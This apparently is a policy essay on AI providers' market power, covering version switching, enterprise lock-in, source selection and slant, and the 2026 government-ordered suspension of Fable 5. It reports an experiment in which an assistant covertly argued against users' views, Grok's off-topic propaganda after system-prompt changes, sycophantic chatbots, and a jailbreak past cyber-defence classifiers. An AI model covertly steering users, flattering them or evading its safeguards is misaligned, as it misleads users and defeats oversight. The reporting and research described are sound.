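Customers move to new versions of models quickly. Zhang and colleagues followed OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026 and found that a leading version typically lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. After a year it had about 4% left. By the time a version's developer announces its retirement, typically eleven months after release, the version has only 2.5% of its peak share. The remaining customers are presumably those who find it hardest to move or have little reason to.

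A version could lose share without any application switching, if the applications that use it become less popular. To check this, Zhang and colleagues used archived pages that list the ten most-used models in each of 277 applications. Within these applications, a leading version's share fell by about 5% a week, which halves it in roughly twelve weeks. The true rate may be higher, because the pages no longer list a version once it drops out of the top ten. Changes in the applications' popularity explained none of the decline, since those that relied on older versions grew slightly faster than the rest.

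Coding tools halved their use of a version in about seven weeks, while role-play and creative-writing applications took about sixteen. After adjustment for versions that were no longer visible in the data, the figures rose to about fourteen and twenty weeks. Half of the new versions that reached an application's top ten did so within about a week of appearing on OpenRouter.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy users can recover the cost of testing a new version within weeks, while light users may never recover it. This is the *S*/*T* calculation from the council example, with the volume of use in place of the number of years. A company that runs coding agents all day can justify spending £10,000 on tests to save a penny per task, but a small housing association that answers forty questions a day cannot.

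Customers can switch models without leaving their provider, as Anthropic customers did when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new version rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed.

Zhang and colleagues attribute about four-fifths of the market share a version loses over its whole first year to newer versions from other companies, and about a seventh to newer versions from the same company. They assume that a new version takes customers from all the others in proportion to their size. When they allowed customers to prefer staying with the same company, the portion of the loss attributed to that company's own newer versions rose to about a third, but rivals still accounted for most of it.

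A model version's market share can also fall while its use stays steady. The market on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical leading version's first year, so among versions still on sale at the end of that year, the typical one's revenue was only 8% lower than at the start. An application may leave its old tasks with the old model and send new ones elsewhere. The old model's provider then has to compete hard for new work, but it may have almost as much power over the customer's existing work as before.

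### Large firms and public bodies

Surveys of large companies show much less switching. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) collects several. In one by Menlo Ventures, only 11% of enterprise teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. In Andreessen Horowitz's survey of 100 very large companies, 81% were using or testing at least three model families in January 2026, up from 68% in mid-2025. Large firms seem to add providers far more often than they drop them.

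Both sponsors have a stake in the answers. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI. According to Nagle and Yue, both have also invested in OpenRouter, which benefits when customers want many models. In *Contested Ground*, Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) also conclude, from a survey they ran of business leaders, that firms use several providers at once, probably because experience with earlier digital systems made them fear lock-in. Three of the four researchers had advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on competition cases, and the fourth joined an Anthropic advisory council after the research.

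Some firms have paid to be able to switch between AI models. JPMorgan built a portal for more than 200,000 employees that can move between outside models, because it did not want to be "beholden to any one model provider". Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, started with OpenAI alone. In 2025, seven models beat Harvey's original system in its own tests on legal tasks. Three of the seven came from other developers, and Harvey added models from Anthropic and Google. Morgan Stanley, by contrast, chose a close partnership with OpenAI.

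A customer that could easily leave may stay because the service is good, so the 11% is not a reliable measure of lock-in. Costa argues that companies keep several providers because each is better at different tasks. If so, a company's second provider may be a poor substitute for its first, and having three contracts may give it less bargaining power than it appears to. To measure lock-in, researchers would need to ask firms what happened when they tried to move, how long it took and what it cost.

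There is even less evidence on public bodies, and none of the studies described here measures how often they switch. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys services for the US federal government, made agreements covering ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within fifteen days. Each agency could adopt any or all of them, for $1, $1 and $0.47 respectively. These prices make it cheap to try all three, but they are also consistent with sellers investing in customers they hope to keep. The agreements show which models agencies may use, but not how many agencies use more than one or have replaced one with another.

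The customers who can clearly leave a provider are developers who use models through a gateway and firms like JPMorgan and Harvey that have built systems to work with several models. The OpenRouter data do not cover people who use a chatbot directly or companies whose contracts commit them to one provider. They also contain little about organisations that buy AI inside another company's product, as Derby does from ICS.AI. If Microsoft moves such an organisation to a newer model, usage records will show a switch that the customer did not choose. Derby's tenants would not appear as customers in any of these records.

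## Control over what people read and learn

When people use an AI model to find things out, its provider influences what they read. It can choose which sources they see, slant the answers, and give so many readers what they need on its own page that the sources lose the visits they depend on. One company often holds all three powers, but each works through different parts of the system, and some are much easier for users to notice than others.

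A model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training on a huge collection of text, and the provider decides what to leave out of that collection. In post-training, the provider teaches the model which answers to prefer and which requests to refuse. Once the model is in use, the provider usually adds a system prompt, hidden instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Many assistants also look up documents before answering (retrieval), and a separate filter may block an answer after the model has written it. The interface determines what appears on the screen and in what order.

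Ball and Hackemann (2026) compare several of these methods in *Position*. Filtering the pre-training text takes the most money and expertise, but it has the deepest effect, because a model cannot repeat a fact it was never trained on unless someone supplies it later. A system prompt costs almost nothing and takes effect at once, but it does not change the model's underlying knowledge.

| Power | Where the provider acts | What a user could notice |
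|---|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Pre-training text, retrieval | Very little, unless the user already knows the missing source or compares services |
| Slanting the answer | Post-training, system prompt, output filter | Refusals and off-topic claims, but seldom a change of emphasis |
| Drawing readers away from sources | Interface | The summary itself, but not what it costs the sources |

### Which sources reach the user

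The sources that AI answers cite can change quickly and without announcement. Google's AI Overviews are generated summaries that usually appear above the ordinary search results and cite some of the pages they draw on. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, compared the overviews for 11,751 search terms on three dates. Shortly before 31 August 2026, overviews cited Amazon in 60% of the cases where it ranked among the top ten ordinary results. A week after that date the figure was 25%, and in November it was 37%. The corresponding figures for Reddit were 51%, 43% and 52%. Similar sites fell about as far in the first week, so Liu suspects that Google had changed how it selects sources.

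Nothing suggests a political motive, and the new selection may have been better. But someone who asked the same question in August and September would have noticed the difference only by comparing the citations, and few people look at them closely. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a study of a panel's browsing records, found that people clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to overviews.

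It is even harder for readers to notice that text is missing when a developer removes it before training, because no citation disappears. According to press reports cited by Ball and Hackemann, Chinese AI companies filter their training text with lists of politically sensitive keywords. Censorship can also affect models whose developers never intended it. Studies have found that Western models withhold information when users write in Simplified Chinese, apparently because the Chinese government had shaped much of the text available in that script.

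*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites another difference between languages: Google's Bard declined questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answered them in English. People who read both languages can quickly discover this by comparing the responses, which those who read only Russian cannot do.

### Fewer readers for the sources

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested how overviews affect the websites they draw on. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and followed each for two weeks in January and February 2026. Participants installed a browser extension and were randomly assigned to one of three groups. For the first group, the extension changed nothing. For the second, it removed the overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. The third group's searches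 were sent to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

In the latest revision of the study, from June 2026, clicks to outside websites fell by 39.8% and searches without such a click rose by 34.5% when an overview was showing. Both percentages apply only to searches for which Google would show an overview, about 41% of the total. For these searches, the trade publication PPC Land reported 0.62 clicks per search when the extension hid the overview and 0.37 when it didn't. The share of searches without a click was 54% with the overview hidden and 73% with it showing, so the 34.5% is a relative increase, equal to about 19 percentage points.

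Across all searches, the effect is roughly half as large. In the April version of the paper, clicks fell from 0.64 to 0.52 per search, or about 19%. Overviews are only part of the reason people stay on Google's pages. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that up to 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website, and in the experiment half of all searches ended that way even with the overviews hidden.

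The number of searches did not measurably change, and neither did clicks on advertisements, which earn Google money. Almost all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page. Links inside the overviews offset little of the loss. Agarwal and Sen estimate that these links received about 8% of all clicks.

Participants with and without overviews gave nearly identical ratings for satisfaction, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. This doesn't prove that overviews are useless, because the survey measured general impressions on five-point scales, not whether people had saved time or found the right answer. More important for the question of control, over 95% of the people whose overviews had disappeared said that they had noticed no change or weren't sure. A company can evidently change how many outside sources people read without their noticing.

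Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured how Google's AI overviews affected visits to Wikipedia. Google made the overviews standard for American users in May 2024 but began doing so in the European Union only in early 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most visits to the German and French editions come from Europe. The study therefore compared monthly visits from search engines to the same articles in different languages from December 2023 to December 2024, using about 500,000 English–German pairs and 531,000 English–French pairs. After May 2024, the English articles lost 5.45% of these visits relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French, or about 100 million visits a month. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) quotes a fall of about 15%, apparently from an earlier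 version of the study.

The comparison assumes that traffic to the editions would otherwise have moved in parallel. The researchers tested how much this assumption could fail before the result disappeared. The decline remains distinguishable from zero if other causes after May 2024 drove the editions apart by no more than 40% of the largest earlier change in the German comparison, and 35% in the French one. That is a modest margin, though the close agreement between two separate comparisons adds some support.

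Five percent is much smaller than the 19% fall the experiment found across all searches, but only 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic is American. If the 19% fall applied only to that traffic, and only to the 90% of searches that go through Google, English Wikipedia would lose about 7% (0.19 × 0.4 × 0.9). Overviews also appeared on fewer searches in 2024 than in 2026.

Wikipedia carries no advertising, but earlier research suggests that its volunteers have more reason to write when more people read their articles. Commercial sites lose income directly when they lose readers. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, the music publisher Stereogum blamed overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D shut down after its traffic fell by 90%. We cannot tell from individual cases like these how much of the loss was due to overviews rather than other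 causes. Some sources may even gain from overviews, since Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention a study that found more comments in Reddit communities after exposure to them.

Chatbots send even fewer readers to other sites. Liu cites a study in which 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another site, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. If this continues, readers could later miss out on articles that nobody finds worth writing, though none of these studies measures that effect.

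### Why publishers stay

Publishers can also exit, by refusing to supply content for Google's AI overviews. Until 2026 this reduced their search traffic, because they had to either leave Google's results or lose the short description under each link. In June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers withhold their content from AI features without a penalty in ordinary search. On 31 August Google made a setting for this available to websites worldwide.

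Hardly any sites used the setting. Liu studied 22,000 sites with the clearest record of refusing AI, those that had already blocked at least one AI crawler (a program that collects pages for AI companies). A week after the setting opened, overviews still cited more than 99.5% of the 14,871 blocking sites with enough records to check. By mid-November, the share of blocking sites without citations had not risen. Only a site's owner can see the setting, so Liu inferred from citations which sites had withdrawn and could have missed a site that withdrew just one section.

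The publishers' problem resembles that of the ten agencies that could afford to leave a supplier only if they left together. A publisher that withdraws alone loses its citation, and Google fills the space with another site's content. Agarwal and Sen point out that the overview reduces clicks whether or not a particular site contributes to it, so the publisher doesn't get its readers back either. Publishers acting together could do more, since the quality of an overview depends on the pages it draws on.

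The right to leave may still help publishers who never use it. A newspaper with reporting that others cannot match can now credibly threaten to withhold it from AI answers, because doing so no longer means disappearing from search. Google reportedly pays about a hundred invited publishers when their content contributes to an answer. Licensing deals over the next few years will show whether the new setting raises such payments.

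### Grok and the visible kind of slant

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok made discredited claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to people who had asked about baseball or sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). xAI, the company behind Grok, blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Ball and Hackemann instead describe a deliberate realignment to the politics of xAI's owner, Elon Musk, who had publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with.

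On either account, changing a few lines of instructions altered what Grok told many people at once. The method was also imprecise. Ball and Hackemann report that a later instruction to be more "politically incorrect" led Grok to praise Hitler.

Users noticed Grok's claims about South Africa because the claims were so far off the subject. If Grok had made them only to people who asked about South African farming, many would have had no reason to suspect that it had been instructed to make them. The episode shows that a provider's system can steer conversations on a large scale, but it is little evidence of how often providers do so more carefully.

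### The same methods for safety and censorship

To AI developers, alignment means making a model act in line with human intentions and values, usually to prevent harm such as explaining how to build a bomb. Ball and Hackemann argue that the same methods work equally well for a censor, because they don't depend on whose values they serve. Making safeguards harder to evade therefore also makes censorship harder to evade.

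Most of their evidence comes from China. Its internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model gives "safe" answers. Developers also need 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Developers can train a model to refuse these prompts the same way they train it to refuse requests for weapons. Output filters add a cruder check. Journalists at the *Financial Times* watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

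Alignment lets a government censor less visibly than it could by banning a model, as China has done with Western ones. Someone who cannot open ChatGPT knows that the state is keeping something from them, but a young user gets no such warning from a model that helps with homework and recipes and leaves out one massacre.

Another reply is that every model must have some defaults. A model asked about Taiwan's status has to respond somehow, and declining to answer is also a choice. A model without post-training wouldn't be neutral either, because it would still reflect the text it learned from, as the experience with Simplified Chinese suggests. Ball and Hackemann accept that no single model can be neutral. They use the word misuse only for violations of internationally recognised human rights and for control that serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge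 it.

The human-rights test is fairly clear. The other test is harder to apply, because a provider that tells its model to stay out of party politics may be protecting both its reputation and its users. The presence of a default therefore proves little. It matters more who chose the default, whether users can find out what it is and whether they can change it. Publishing the rules, or asking the public to help write them, makes a default easier to dispute but does not make it neutral. Ghosh and colleagues propose an interface that shows several perspectives side by side instead of a single answer, but its effect on users is largely untested.

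The law protects people unevenly. Ball and Hackemann note that European rules forbid some manipulative practices, but that in the United States the constitutional right to free speech may partly shield a company that slants its own model.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers pay people to discuss a political subject with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. The chatbots often succeed, but these experiments don't show how much a provider could sway people during everyday use. To find out, Velez and colleagues built their own assistant, which ran on two commercial models and offered web search, file uploads and voice, much like ChatGPT.

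The researchers recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used the assistant for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them. For 1,422 people, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It had to argue briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally, as in a conversation about jobs or taxes. The other participants used the same assistant without the instruction. The researchers assigned 632 of these to one conversation, at the end of the eight weeks, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, and about four in five took part.

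The hidden argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. If a payment of $1,500 a month were on the ballot, the hidden argument would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21 points. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

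This is partly because the argument rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of the treated participants never encountered it. The researchers had chosen basic income because it comes up more easily than abortion or immigration.

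Low exposure explains only some of the gap. Treatment raised the chance of hearing the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the argument affected only those who heard it, its effect on them was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. A passing remark is probably a weak form of persuasion. The passages about basic income had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

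The treated group also rated the assistant as more biased and more intent on persuading them, and said they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. The differences were small, at 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations, and the group sent about as many messages as the others. Participants were paid for regular use, which may have kept them from leaving.

### When users raise the subject

These results are more reassuring about a provider that has to work a subject into conversation than about one that waits for users to ask about it. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a side test in which they paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. Under hidden instructions, the assistant presented social media as good for mental health to a randomly chosen half and gave the rest a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about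 five times the effect of eight weeks of asides. The shift shrank to 0.10 after three weeks and was indistinguishable from zero after nine.

Participants in the side test talked about social media because the researchers asked them to, so the test only approximates what happens when people are curious about the topic. But it removes the obstacle that weakened the main experiment, because a slanted assistant doesn't have to find an opening when the user raises the topic.

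Velez and colleagues reply that such conversations are rare. They cite an analysis by Anthropic of Americans' conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, 0.01% would still be 10,000 requests a day. The researchers expect people who raise politics to hold firm views already. That seems likely when people ask about presidential candidates, but less likely when they ask what an obscure ballot measure would do. Politics, policy and social issues more broadly made up 5.75% of the conversations, and the figures leave out health, money and other subjects on which people often want advice.

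The main experiment also did not test omission, since the assistant added arguments but did not hide a study, a candidate or a competing product. In the side test, the researchers gave the assistant a hidden instruction to search for and cite evidence of social media's benefits, avoid contrary sources, and argue for social media. Because the instruction combined these tactics, the result cannot show how much the choice of sources contributed. The researchers also did not train a model to persuade, which earlier work suggests would make it more effective. However, other features of the study probably made persuasion easier than it would be in practice, especially the payments for frequent use and a subject on which few people have settled opinions.

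### Exit and hidden slant

Hirschman saw that customers can discipline a provider by leaving only if they notice that its service has got worse. The field experiment on Google search incidentally illustrates this. Participants sent to AI Mode could see at once that their search page had changed. Many removed the extension or found a way around it, and those who stayed rated their satisfaction more than a point lower on a five-point scale. Participants whose AI overviews disappeared without notice left at about the same rate as those whose pages the extension hadn't touched, although what they read had changed considerably.

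A provider that openly slants answers therefore takes a commercial risk. Participants in the study by Velez and colleagues were mildly suspicious, which suggests that even restrained argument carries some of that risk, and arguing more often or more forcefully would increase it. Omissions don't give users the same cue. If an assistant never mentions a critical report about a company, the user still gets an answer that reads well and has no reason to cancel a subscription. The provider's revenue stays the same, so its managers get no warning, even if the omission was an accident.

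Users' ability to switch providers can also reward providers for slant that users enjoy. Ghosh and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots endorsed users' views and conduct almost 50% more often than other people did, and users trusted and preferred the more flattering chatbots. A provider that made its chatbot less flattering might therefore lose customers to one that didn't.

Using two assistants makes hidden slant easier to catch, because a fact missing from one answer may appear in the other. This fails if both models have the same gap, which may well happen if they learned from the same censored text. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could ask chatbots the same questions over time and look for changes. Auditors can ask far more questions than any user, but an auditor using a blank account might never detect an instruction aimed at people with particular opinions,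 like the one in Velez and colleagues' experiment.

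## Control over whether a service runs, changes or stops

A council with a spreadsheet program on its own computers can keep using it as before if the maker raises the price, stops selling it or goes bankrupt, though the program may miss security updates. Derby does not have its own copy of the model behind Darcie. Customers of a remotely run model send it text and get text back, while the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, stay on servers that the provider controls or rents. Many customers share the same few versions, so a provider can change or end a service for all of them at once. A government with authority over the provider can order it to do so.

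Customers may lose access to a model without warning. On the evening of 12 June 2026, the programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent "hi" about once a minute to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable public model. The log in Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) shows a reply at 9:58 p.m. Washington time and, a minute later, an error message recommending an older model, Opus 4.8.

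### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier, on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable had strong safeguards that made it suitable for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a few partners working on cyber defence. The safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that might help someone break into computers. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests to get past such safeguards.

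On Thursday 11 June Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a call at 1 p.m. on Friday to take down both models within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, with no further details. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m.

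The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Blocking connections from abroad would therefore not have been enough, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, called a global shutoff "the path of least resistance" for a service that all customers share. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night but kept its other models running.

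The government relaxed the order in stages, exempting certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifting the controls on both models on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in exchange to look for security problems and fix them, help write standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use.

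| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Anthropic's other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General public | A few approved partners | Available |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers | Available |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations | Available |
| From 1 July | General public, worldwide | Approved US organisations at first, with talks about others | Available |

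This was a new use of export law. The Commerce Department had said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring such use under export law, because the law had not traditionally covered it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog treats it as an open question whether a company exports anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but Anthropic had complied within five hours, before any court could rule.

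### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the government's reasons on X that weekend. As reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), he said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that it had reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. If the jailbreak worked broadly, the concern was reasonable, because anyone with a Fable account could have gained abilities that Anthropic reserved for approved partners. Officials also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. It is unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said that the White House had not raised Chinese access with it.

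Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. After more than two weeks of checks, it said every model it had tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most worrying result, a demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had seen the Amazon report through Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

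The public evidence supports Anthropic on the technical question, though Anthropic produced most of it. The company did eventually fix the problem as the government had asked, by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

Customers had no part in this argument and would have lost the service whichever side was right. A contract with Anthropic cannot bind the Commerce Department. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that companies' plans for losing a supplier had not covered a shutdown that the law requires and the supplier cannot fix. They report that some businesses had already built the models into their operations and had to stop in the middle of tasks.

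Even so, the damage was probably modest, because few customers can have come to rely on a three-day-old model and older models were still available. Willison, for example, used Opus 4.8 for a programming job the next day. An order covering a model that hospitals had used for two years would have done far more harm.

### Foreign customers

The suspension of Fable 5 applied to all customers, including those in the United States. Reuters reported on the first day that Anthropic was disabling the models for all users, in Dey, Dastin and Thomas's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Some other coverage made the suspension sound like a decision by Anthropic to leave Europe. The headline of Chandler's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* (2026) calls it Anthropic's withdrawal, though the article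 names the export controls as the cause. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) refers to restrictions "for non-US users".

An earlier restriction may have added to the confusion. In May, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that Anthropic had limited an earlier Mythos model to a select group of mainly American companies and government agencies. European banks and governments could not use it to test their defences. Anthropic imposed that restriction itself, whereas the US government issued the June order, which treated French and Chinese citizens alike.

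Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. That seems right about the government's intentions, since its stated concern was a jailbreak and the order did not single out Europe. But European governments still had reason to worry, because the United States had cut them off without meaning to target them. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the European Union had to negotiate with the White House rather than with Anthropic. Britain also sought an exemption, and reports at the time suggested that it would not get one. The first customers to get Mythos 5 back, on 26 June, were American organisations, so for a few days nationality did decide who had the service.

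Satellite navigation is a precedent for this kind of control. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make Europe pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

China also controls access to AI. It bans ChatGPT and other Western models, while Anthropic prohibits the use of its products from within China. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or APIs. Foreign customers could therefore keep using Chinese models remotely, whereas the American order applied to remote use. The draft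 also exempts technology that is already public, but Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could restrict its companies' future models, which would leave countries that rely on Chinese open-weight models with only the older ones.

### The Pentagon as a customer

The US government depends on AI providers too. According to EFF, an American digital-rights group, it relied on Anthropic's models in classified systems for years. The Pentagon then sought terms allowing it to use the models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic declined. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the company wanted to rule out fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. Early in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for its contractors.

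The dispute was about who sets the terms of use, and each side was trying to avoid depending on the other's judgement. If a military needs a supplier's permission for a lawful operation, an unelected company gains a say in defence policy. But if the supplier gives up all limits, it has to trust the government's interpretation of the law, including in classified work that outsiders cannot examine.

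Courts have ruled for each side. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), a later note from the same law firm, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

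The majority's reasoning describes the position of anyone who uses a remotely run model, because the provider can always influence the model. Derby's council is exposed in the same way to the companies behind Darcie, but has far less power to do anything about it.

The Pentagon was able to drop Anthropic as a provider, and in June Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated having thrown the company out of the building "forever". Agencies and contractors that had built systems on Claude did not make that decision. Any agency that had accepted the $1 offer of August 2025 and then lost Claude had to do the usual work of switching.

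This dispute may have influenced the export order, but the public evidence does not establish the motive. EFF accuses the administration of repeatedly singling out one company, while Sacks has denied any connection. An official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos, which would explain why the order named only Anthropic's models.

### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

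OpenAI twice removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a government order. The model had been the default for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. Users protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored it. The company later acknowledged that some people needed more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would retire the model, and it did so on 13 February, about six months after restoring it.

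Even during those months they did not always get the model they had chosen. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model mid-conversation if the subject was sensitive or emotional.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) studied the campaign through 61,846 public posts on X, written in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu defined categories for the posts' subjects and arguments and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort the posts into them. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, about 40% gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to the changes.

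| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of the answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider social values | 25% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a post could give two reasons. Only 2.3% of the classified posts were mainly about alternatives or how to move to them. People who join a campaign to keep a model are unlikely to be typical ChatGPT users, so the figures describe the campaign rather than public opinion. The average account also posted about ten times, and a few very active people may have strongly influenced the results.

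The protest was largest around the final retirement, but this time OpenAI went ahead. It also had a safety argument, saying that GPT-5 had reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. In April 2025, it had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o too flattering.

Some versions of GPT-4o remained available through OpenAI's API after OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT. When Wu's study appeared, developers could still use a fixed version from November 2024. But on 17 February 2026, OpenAI removed the API version that matched the later ChatGPT model, and it had not released a fixed copy to replace it, so even users willing to pay for the API could not get back the version they had last used.

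Changes to a model can be especially hard on young people who use chatbots for companionship. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that appeared to come from teenagers. Many felt guilt or grief even though they knew their companion was artificial. Their control over the relationship depended partly on model changes and service interruptions. The study selected posts about attachment and overuse, so it cannot show how common such distress is. It recommends that companies let users take their data with them when they leave and offer them emotional as well as technical support.

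Customers had more success with Fable 5. The day after its launch, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic was reversing hidden limits on the model after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". In July the company dropped a plan to remove Fable 5 from all its subscriptions and kept it in the more expensive ones. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) attributes that decision to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is one observer's interpretation, but it fits Emerson's theory that power depends on the alternatives. Subscribers who wanted a very capable model could get one from OpenAI, while people who wanted GPT-4o itself had no alternative.

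### Models for approved customers

Fable 5 became available to the public again, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations. On 26 June, at the government's request, another AI developer also released its new models first to a small group of partners. It told the government who they were and described the arrangement as short-term. An official told Axios that any future model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. By November Anthropic was offering Fable 5.2 to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research had to apply for Mythos 5.2, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

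The main argument for such restrictions is that a model which finds flaws in software is as useful to attackers as to defenders. If defenders get it first, they can fix the flaws before attackers find them. Woodward and Rogoyski give an example of this danger, a 2025 spying campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's ordinary coding agent against about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, though only a few of the break-ins succeeded.

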